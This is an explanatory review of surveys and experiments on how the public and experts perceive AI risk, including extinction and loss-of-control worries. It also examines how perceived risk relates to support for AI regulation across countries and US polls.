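| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +61 | +67 | +65 |
| divides society | +42 | +44 | +47 | +58 |
| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +60 | +36 | −11 |

On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5). They also gave risk less weight when judging overall value. In a comparison of individuals rather than statements, an extra point of perceived risk lowered value by 0.36 points among the public and 0.20 among the experts. The corresponding increases for perceived benefit were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.62 points.

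The public and the experts largely agreed, however, about surveillance and job losses. They differed most over whether the more dramatic outcomes would happen. On average, the public mildly expected people to lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts mildly expected that they would not. Both groups doubted that AI would destroy humanity, but the experts were much surer that it would not.

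The 119 experts rated 15 statements each, so only about 25 rated any one statement. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on a statement's average rating would be about 25 points. The differences in expected extinction and loss of control are too large to be explained by sampling error, but the experts' greater worry about a divided society may well be due to chance.

The expert sample was not random either. The researchers emailed about 450 people, including their own collaborators, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Most of the experts lived in Germany, 93 of the 119 were men, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Older members of the public saw more risk in AI, so age may account for part of the apparent effect of expertise.

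Other experts seem more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They put dangerous capabilities among the five most likely sources of severe harm in the next five years. This is compatible with the German results, since an AI system could do severe harm without destroying humanity or escaping control, but it would be misleading to summarize expert opinion as unworried.

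### Germany and China

Results from one country may not hold in another. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany about the 71 statements. The Chinese participants saw less risk (+4 versus +18), more benefit (+22 versus +7) and much more overall value (+20 versus −12). They also gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight, with coefficients of −0.46 and 0.48, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk.

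This is weak evidence about the two countries. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and one Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. Most participants were young and well educated. Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, which produced some peculiar results. The Germans rated increased social justice through AI as the riskiest development of all, at +83, but the same statement scored only +28 in the survey of 1,100 Germans.

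The average risk score in the larger German survey was 16 points higher than in the small German sample, while the small German and Chinese samples differed by 15 points. The risk gap between the countries may therefore not reflect culture, since two groups of Germans differed by about as much. The difference in overall value is harder to dismiss, because it was 32 points between the countries and only 8 between the two German samples.

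Other studies suggest that people in China like AI more but don't necessarily fear it less. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues that found higher acceptance of AI in China than in Germany but no corresponding difference in fear. In Jungherr's nine-country survey, Chinese respondents also gave military AI higher ratings than Germans did.

### AI beside nuclear power

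Brauner's team also placed the 71 statements on maps. *Mapping acceptance* (2024), which explains the method, notes that these maps look similar to Slovic's map of hazards. But the AI maps have different axes (risk against benefit, or likelihood against value) and contain only statements about AI, so they can't show whether people dread AI more than nuclear power or find it less familiar.

The closest thing to such a comparison is the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including both nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) describe it in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. In one online sample, 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and in another, 2,360 people rated them on the nine qualities of the 1978 study, such as dread, newness and whether the risk kills many people at once. Each item received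 roughly 150 ratings of risk and almost 50 on each quality.

The team used principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, to reduce the nine qualities to a few combined scores. Two scores accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second only partly matched unknown risk. Newness and being unknown to those exposed were related to the first score at least as strongly as to the second. The division into dread and unknown risk seems too simple for this much longer list.

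People have rated AI and nuclear energy on the same scales, but Hussain and colleagues discuss the overall shape of the map rather than AI's place on it. They also finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. There seems to be no published map of where AI has stood since then. This gap matters because a new map could show whether dread of AI has fallen as people have got used to it.

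A new map would also have to split AI into several items, because risk scores in the German survey ran from −23 for AI being humorous to +68 for its misuse by criminals. A single point labelled "artificial intelligence" would average over these differences and partly reflect whichever use of AI respondents thought of first. This is less of a problem for nuclear power, which is more clearly defined.

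### Age, gender, familiarity and politics

In the large German sample, older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI. The correlation between age and perceived risk was 0.20, so age accounts for about 4% of the variation in risk ratings. Gender was not significantly related to perceived risk or benefit. Women gave AI a slightly lower overall value than men did, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how ready people felt to use AI and other technology.

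People who felt more knowledgeable and confident about AI saw less risk in it (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that teaching people about AI could reduce their worry, but a survey taken at one time can't show this, since people who already like AI may be more inclined to learn about it. The questions also measured how prepared people felt, not how often they used AI.

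People who know more don't always worry less, either. Brauner and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who were better educated, more interested in politics and better informed about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. Using a chatbot and knowing about its failures are different kinds of familiarity and may have opposite effects on perceived risk. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covers 64 studies of AI built for specific tasks and finds that they focus on Asia and North America, so the German pattern needs more checking within Europe.

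Brauner's team did not examine political outlook. The party gap in the AP-NORC poll doesn't show whether supporters of different parties fear different harms, because the poll question was about the pace of AI development.

### How worried people are about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a June 2024 study in which 4,800 Americans rated several possible effects of AI from 1 to 10. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophes than immediate harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, and they thought catastrophes were less likely within ten years. But they rated the two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they happened.

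Gilardi, one of the two political scientists who ran the study, says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings of capability and likelihood support this claim better than the ratings of impact do. A low likelihood rating also doesn't show that someone is unconcerned. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Someone who agreed would rate extinction as unlikely but could still think a 5% chance was far too high.

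These ratings come from a single survey, so they can't show whether worry about extinction is growing. The Quinnipiac and ABC polls from autumn 2026 can't show this either, because they asked different questions. Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question, with the same answer options, at different times.

The same problem arises when comparing countries or harms. Brauner's German respondents saw more risk in losing control of AI than in job losses, while Americans rated catastrophes below immediate harms. But the German question was about risk to the respondent personally, and losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. The same German respondents also thought AI would probably destroy many jobs and probably would not destroy humanity, which is close to the American result.

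### What extinction headlines changed

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

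The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

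These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
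| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The adjusted P accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

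The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, and the only clear change among them was an increase. They should have fallen if the warnings had distracted people from those harms.

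The exception is the May experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. The June result's unadjusted P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect on this one measure is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

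### Distraction outside an experiment

People who worry that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms are often thinking of competition for limited news space, legislators' time and money. Participants in the experiment could rate every harm highly, so their ratings don't measure that competition. The survey questions also mentioned immediate harms directly, which reminded participants of the harms that extinction warnings supposedly make people forget. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank harms, which is a closer test, and they report that immediate harms remained top priorities even among people who had read the warnings.

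*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions can neglect a problem even when most voters still care about it. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

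*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and so draws attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT itself could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. It accepts, though, that warnings could distract people if they were abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms. Headlines can describe a future catastrophe without playing down current harms, so an experiment on ordinary extinction headlines may not test the warnings most likely to distract people.

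### How long a warning lasts

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five headlines in the same survey in which people read them. They ran three experiments over several months but excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier one, so they never tested whether the effect lasted. The increase in perceived catastrophic risk might have disappeared by the next day, or grown as people noticed more stories on the subject.

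The finding about present harms has the same limitation. Five headlines did not reduce concern about bias or job losses, but years of front pages about extinction might. Repeated warnings could instead increase every kind of concern about AI, and there is a hint of this in the February results.

Other warnings about AI have been followed by larger or smaller changes in people's views. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, the alarming text made at most a small difference to support for AI. The audience at the Harvard event raised its estimates of existential risk considerably, but its members had chosen to attend a long discussion.

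The contrast may mean that a full argument persuades people better than a headline, or just that the Harvard audience was ready to be persuaded. An experiment could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to read headlines, a full argument or an unrelated article, then asking them all the same questions again a month later.

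## How perceived risk turns into support for regulation

The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people can accept that and still want nothing done about it. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk barely predicted whether people wanted older hazards made safer. For AI, how strongly perceived risk predicts support for regulation depends heavily on the type of regulation people are asked about.

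### A strong link and a weak one

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and one about harm to future generations. They also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans.

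The link remained after adjusting for age, gender, income, education, politics and trust. A risk score one standard deviation higher (1.6 points on a seven-point scale) was associated with support that was 0.59 standard deviations higher for bans (roughly one point) and 0.49 higher for slowing down (roughly three quarters of a point).

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a much weaker link. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk for society, and how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. The two answers correlated at 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in agreement.

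Much of the difference comes from what the questions asked. Most people think AI needs some regulation (the average answer was 5.28 out of 7), and AI enthusiasts can easily agree, since useful products like cars and medicines are regulated too. Supporting a ban on AI is much harder for someone who thinks it is safe.

The correlation in the seven-country survey also understates the relationship between perceived risk and support for regulation, because it captures only a linear trend and the relationship is not linear. After adjustment for country, age, education and other traits, people who saw AI as more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. But people who answered "neither" scored 0.21 points lower than the opportunity group. Many of them probably have no strong opinion about AI. Pooling the countries weakens the correlation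 further, because Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could have inflated the American figures, since the questions about risk and policy all asked people to agree or disagree. Average agreement was 4.90 with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI and 3.40 with the one reversed statement, which opposed such regulation. These add up to 8.30, while perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8, so acquiescence seems to have been mild on average.

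### Choosing between two proposals

None of these questions made people give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, which shows people two options with randomly varied features and asks them to choose. This is one of their pairs:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
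| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A single choice doesn't show whether someone cares about safety, distrusts technology firms or dislikes international bodies. But a computer assigns the features at random, so over thousands of pairs, safety proposals come from governments as often as from firms and are national as often as international. If people still choose safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

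The marginal mean is the measure of how often they do so. For safety, it is:

marginal mean = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown

Respondents chose one proposal from every pair, so a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Across all respondents, this gave 256,302 judgements of individual proposals.

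The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. It was about three points higher for government authority than for self-regulation by firms, and about three points higher for international than for national regulation. The purpose of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as who would write them or where they would apply.

The 12-point gap makes the preference for safety look smaller than it was. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, and half of the safety proposals in such pairs win whatever people think. If p is the share who chose safety when it was up against innovation, then:

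0.563 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p

This gives a p of about 0.61, so about 61% of people chose safety and 39% chose innovation when they had to choose between the two purposes.

Many of these preferences were probably weak. Respondents picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem creates a false preference for safety, because safety proposals appeared equally often in both positions, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

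People rated the proposals similarly. On the seven-point scale, the published estimates imply an average of 4.8 for the most popular combination (safety, governments, international) and 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms, national). Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign of broad support for regulation. It could also mean that people mildly approve of most reasonable-sounding proposals.

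Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so the choices can't show whether people would have preferred no regulation. "Regulation to strengthen innovation" is also a slightly odd proposal. Someone who cares a lot about innovation may think rules are the wrong way to promote it, and choose safety because they see keeping people safe as the purpose of rules.

The preference for safety over innovation was 13.7 points for warfare, 12.1 for the workplace and 11.8 for policing. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, although people who fear killer robots might be expected to demand far more safety in warfare. Warfare stood out more in the preference for international rules, which was 5.0 points there and about two points in the other areas, perhaps because one army's restraint does little good if its enemy doesn't share it.

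### The seven countries

Results differ widely between countries, which the pooled figure does not show. The first three columns show the percentage-point gap between the two versions of each feature, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) |
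|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.30 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |

In China, the preference for safety narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.072). The estimate was fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so if Chinese respondents prefer safety at all, the preference is far weaker than in Britain or Germany.

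The Indian result is less certain. Lundgren and Tallberg count India among the countries that prefer safety, but in their main analysis the gap just misses statistical significance there too. Only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so some of those people carry about 60 times the weight of some other respondents. A few unusual answers can therefore move the average. Without the weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries, though the sample is then less like the population.

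Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more value on growth driven by technology. The Chinese figures also show that wanting regulation is different from wanting caution, since Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but cared least whether its purpose was safety. They clearly preferred the government to be in charge, although some may have been reluctant to say otherwise in a survey.

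### What predicts a preference for safety

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who scored AI from 1 to 3 on a scale from opportunity to risk with people who scored it from 5 to 7. Those who saw more risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did people who found the consequences of AI unpredictable and people who expected it to affect them badly. Perceived risk made less difference to whether people preferred governments or firms, or national or international rules.

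This helps explain the weak correlation of 0.11. Perceived risk does little to distinguish people who want regulation from those who don't, because the second group is small. It better predicts what people want the regulation to do.

Social position also mattered. In an unplanned analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, which also preferred governments over firms more strongly. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

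Left-right ideology made little difference. The researchers measured it with three questions about equal incomes, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. They had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government control of AI, but the difference was modest, and people on both sides were about equally likely to put safety first.

### A network of German opinions

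A German study seems to contradict this. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, concluded that support for legal requirements depends strongly on whether people think current policy is adequate and on their political alignment. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German government's press office commissioned in June 2023. The survey drew a probability sample, so it is probably more representative than the seven-country survey's online panels.

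The researchers analysed the survey answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows pointing to each variable from the variables that directly help predict it. Once a computer learns the arrows and their probabilities from the survey, researchers can fix one answer and calculate how the likely answers to other questions change.

About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The network gives these probabilities for different groups:

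| Group | Wants legal requirements |
|---|---|
| Thinks the EU's AI regulation is not strict enough | 93.4% |
| Thinks it is appropriate | 92.2% |
| Doesn't know | 87.6% |
| Thinks it is too strict | 72.9% |
| Would vote for the left | 94.4% |
| Would vote for the right | 87.6% |
| Other, including non-voters | 83.9% |

According to Cremaschi and colleagues, views on the EU regulation explain 32.9% of the variance in support and voting intention explains 13.4%. These shares look too large for the table. The formula they give is:

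share explained = variance of the group averages / variance of all the answers

Because 90% of people said yes, the variance of the answers is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The average answers of the groups holding each of the four opinions about the EU regulation, weighted by group size, have a variance of only 0.004. These opinions therefore explain about 4.5% of the variance in answers. The same calculation gives about 2% for voting intention. Both published figures are about seven times larger, which suggests that they describe variation in the network's predictions and not in people's answers. Voting intention and opinions about the regulation's adequacy are among the best predictors in the network, but they do little to predict individual answers.

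The link with adequacy is also partly circular, because someone who opposes legal requirements will naturally call a planned regulation too strict. Opinions about that regulation can't have been very firm, since 77% of respondents had not heard of it.

Fear is more clearly linked to opinions of the EU's plans. Among those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But combining the published tables implies that about 91% of the first group and 88% of the second wanted legal requirements. As in the seven-country survey, fear apparently has little effect on whether people want rules and a much larger effect on how strict they want them to be.

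*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar pattern in earlier studies of experts on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Experts who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation and less satisfied with existing rules.

### Left and right

The two studies' results on politics are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Germany, left-wing voters were about seven percentage points more likely than right-wing voters to want legal requirements, but large majorities of both groups wanted them. In the seven countries, people on the left were also more supportive of regulation, by about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

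The studies also measured politics differently. The German one used voting intention, which partly reflects loyalty to a party and its leaders, who may have taken a position on AI. The seven-country survey asked about economic beliefs. Support for public ownership may mean different things in Brazil and China, so pooling countries could cancel out real divisions within them. Part of the German difference is not between left and right, because the least supportive group was the one that included non-voters, who may just be less interested in policy.

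Politics may matter more among people who worry about AI. In Cremaschi and colleagues' network for Germans who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, voting intention still had a direct link to support for legal requirements. There was no direct link in the network for those who saw AI as an opportunity, or as both. This may be because people who see a danger turn to their party for a view on what to do about it, though the survey can't show this.

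In the United States, Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were slightly more supportive of banning advanced AI, while political orientation made no difference to support for slowing it down. These views don't look like the usual political divide over regulating business, at least in surveys from 2023 and 2025. That could change if the parties start to campaign on the issue.

### Distrust of firms and distrust of governments

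People who don't trust technology companies to put safety before profit have a reason to want them regulated, but they may doubt that regulation will work if they don't trust the government either. Many people seem to be in this position. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public generally supports regulating AI but has only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments.

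In the American survey, people who trusted AI companies and AI systems more were less supportive of slowing AI down, while people who trusted government more were more supportive. Bullock and colleagues adjusted these results for the other factors, including perceived risk. Each figure is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust.

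| Trust in | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Among people who trust companies equally, those who trust the government more want more restriction. Without adjusting for trust in companies, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for either policy. This is because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50), and trust in companies is associated with less support for restriction.

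"Trust" is also a slightly misleading name for this measure. Two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it largely measures whether people expect rules to work. The third question, about trusting governments, correlated negatively with support for slowing AI when taken alone (−0.28). Some people probably trust governments, companies and machines alike and see little need for anyone to intervene.

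In the seven-country survey, neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies was significantly linked to agreement that AI requires regulation, but both affected whom people wanted to write the rules. People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government authority, while those who trusted technology companies more had a weaker one, though even they slightly favoured governments. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to self-regulation where the state is less able to control complex technology, which could explain the results in Brazil and perhaps South Africa.

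Distrust of companies seems to raise demand for rules most when people think the government can enforce them. People who fear AI but trust neither companies nor the government may still tell pollsters that AI should be regulated, but make no effort to get a law passed.

### Whether perceived risk causes the support

The conjoint experiment randomized only the features of the proposals, so it can show cause and effect only for those features. A focus on safety caused more people to choose a proposal. Respondents who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, but this is only a correlation because their perception of risk was not randomized.

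As with the polls, support for regulation could instead influence perceived risk. Beaudrie and colleagues treated a preference for strict regulation as a possible predictor of how much risk an expert sees, the reverse of what Bullock and colleagues assumed. A general suspicion of new technology could also produce both opinions.

An experiment to settle this would have to change perceived risk in a randomly chosen group, check that it had changed, and then ask everyone about policy. If a text changes both, and affects support only by changing perceived risk, then:

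effect of each point of risk = change in support / change in perceived risk

Suppose a warning raises perceived risk by 0.5 points and support for slowing AI by 0.2. Each extra point of perceived risk would then add 0.4 points of support. This estimate relies on the weak assumption that the warning affects support only through perceived risk. A warning that mentions a careless company may also make readers angry at the company, and one that quotes a senator may remind them that regulation is possible. Using several different warnings would help, since they are unlikely to all have the same side effects.

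Existing experiments only partly test whether perceived danger increases support for regulation. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology will affect jobs, then asked about regulating AI. According to Bullock and colleagues, information about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is good evidence that a threat can create support in some people, but a person can want to protect jobs without thinking AI is dangerous. Bingaman and colleagues tested an alarming text that came closer to the intuition about danger, but it had no significant effect on support for AI compared with no extra text.

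*The As-If Machine* (2026) is about science funding and satellite security, but researchers could adapt its design. Some participants spend six or seven minutes writing with an AI tool that uses their personal information to make a distant policy risk feel close. Others read an expert's description of the risk. A placebo group uses the same tool to imagine something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity or seeing sounds turn into colours. This rules out the possibility that simply writing with an AI changes people's minds. The researchers preregistered a test of whether feeling closer to the risk explains any change in attitudes.

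They aimed for 300 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. A study of AI would probably need more people. Suppose a warning raises perceived risk by 0.25 standard deviations, and the entire link between perceived risk and support for slowing AI among Americans is causal. Support would then rise by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.49), and an 80% chance of detecting a change that small would require more than 1,000 people per group.

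## How firm the support is when regulation has a cost

Most Americans want AI regulated when pollsters don't mention a cost. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%), Republicans (61%) and AI's heaviest users wanted more. A poll for a Harvard research centre, reported in MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

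Regulation can delay useful products, raise prices, help foreign rivals and give officials more power. Someone who would accept none of these effects can still tell a pollster that AI needs more rules. Questions that mention a drawback are a better test of how firm the support is, though the results depend a good deal on how the pollster describes the drawback and what other options the question offers.

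### Slowing down or stopping

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026. The share who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%. The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken about a week apart:

| What AI companies should do | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September |
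|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30% | 12% |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% |
| Go faster | 5% | 7% |

Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News and YouGov asked only about the speed of AI research and development. Quinnipiac's extra words make a stop sound temporary, and they imply that nobody has evaluated the systems yet. The polls used different samples, and some people may have changed their minds between them, but the wording probably explains much of the gap in their results.

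Reuters and Ipsos asked about slowing AI development in the same week as CBS. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS also found 55% support, but 44% opposition. CBS offered the current pace as an option, which is a comfortable choice for people without a strong view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, many such people probably said they weren't sure. A politician would therefore get very different estimates from the two polls of how many voters would resent a slowdown.

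### What people say they would give up

Slower progress is the cost that pollsters mention most often. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.

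These results are weaker evidence of firm support than they look, because many respondents don't consider slower AI a cost. In the AP-NORC poll from the same week as Quinnipiac's, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and for them choosing safety standards also brings a slowdown they want. The questions also don't specify how long the delay would be, so respondents can imagine a six-month wait for a better chatbot or a ten-year wait for a cancer drug, whichever they find easier to accept. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which makes regulation sound like the status quo, when the United States had very few federal rules written for AI in 2025.

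The risk of falling behind China is a better test of support for regulation, since most Americans want to be ahead. Vigers and Lall report that 79% think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether they would choose safety or staying ahead if they couldn't have both.

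A few days earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 80% of registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks and about 20% favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Opposition to caution is clearly higher in these polls than in the questions about slower development, so some people do care about staying ahead. But few people would say they are against responsible development, and neither question, as reported, specified that being careful would mean falling behind.

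In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did, but doesn't give the percentage.

People who want both safety rules and the lead may not believe they have to choose. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep the rules and 79% wanted the lead, so at least 59% wanted both (80 + 79 − 100). If they think careful companies will win anyway, they may not see the pollster's "even if" as describing a real loss. An event that made the loss seem real could then change their answers.

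No published poll seems to have asked Americans to choose between AI rules and higher prices. At present, rising prices may increase support for restrictions. Claims Journal reports that rising electricity prices are driving a backlash against data centres, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a new one in their community. But safety rules could themselves raise prices, for example by making a chatbot subscription more expensive. A pollster could measure how this affects support by telling random groups of respondents that a rule would add $1, $5 or $20 to their monthly bill.

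Pollsters also have not properly tested whether people would still support regulation if it meant a larger government. The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. This measures whom people trust to set standards, not whether they would accept a new agency with its own budget and inspectors. Gallup's results suggest that support is weaker for a government role. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the government should write them. About as many (53%) said companies should write shared rules, and respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

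These are the choices side by side:

| Cost | Poll and sample | Choice offered | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require independent safety standards even if they slow AI development, or not | 86% | 9% |
| Slower development | Gallup, 2025, adults | Maintain safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
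| Falling behind other countries | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |
| Falling behind China | Fox News, December 2025, registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Falling behind China | Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead may go to China, or not | a majority | not given |
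| More government control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
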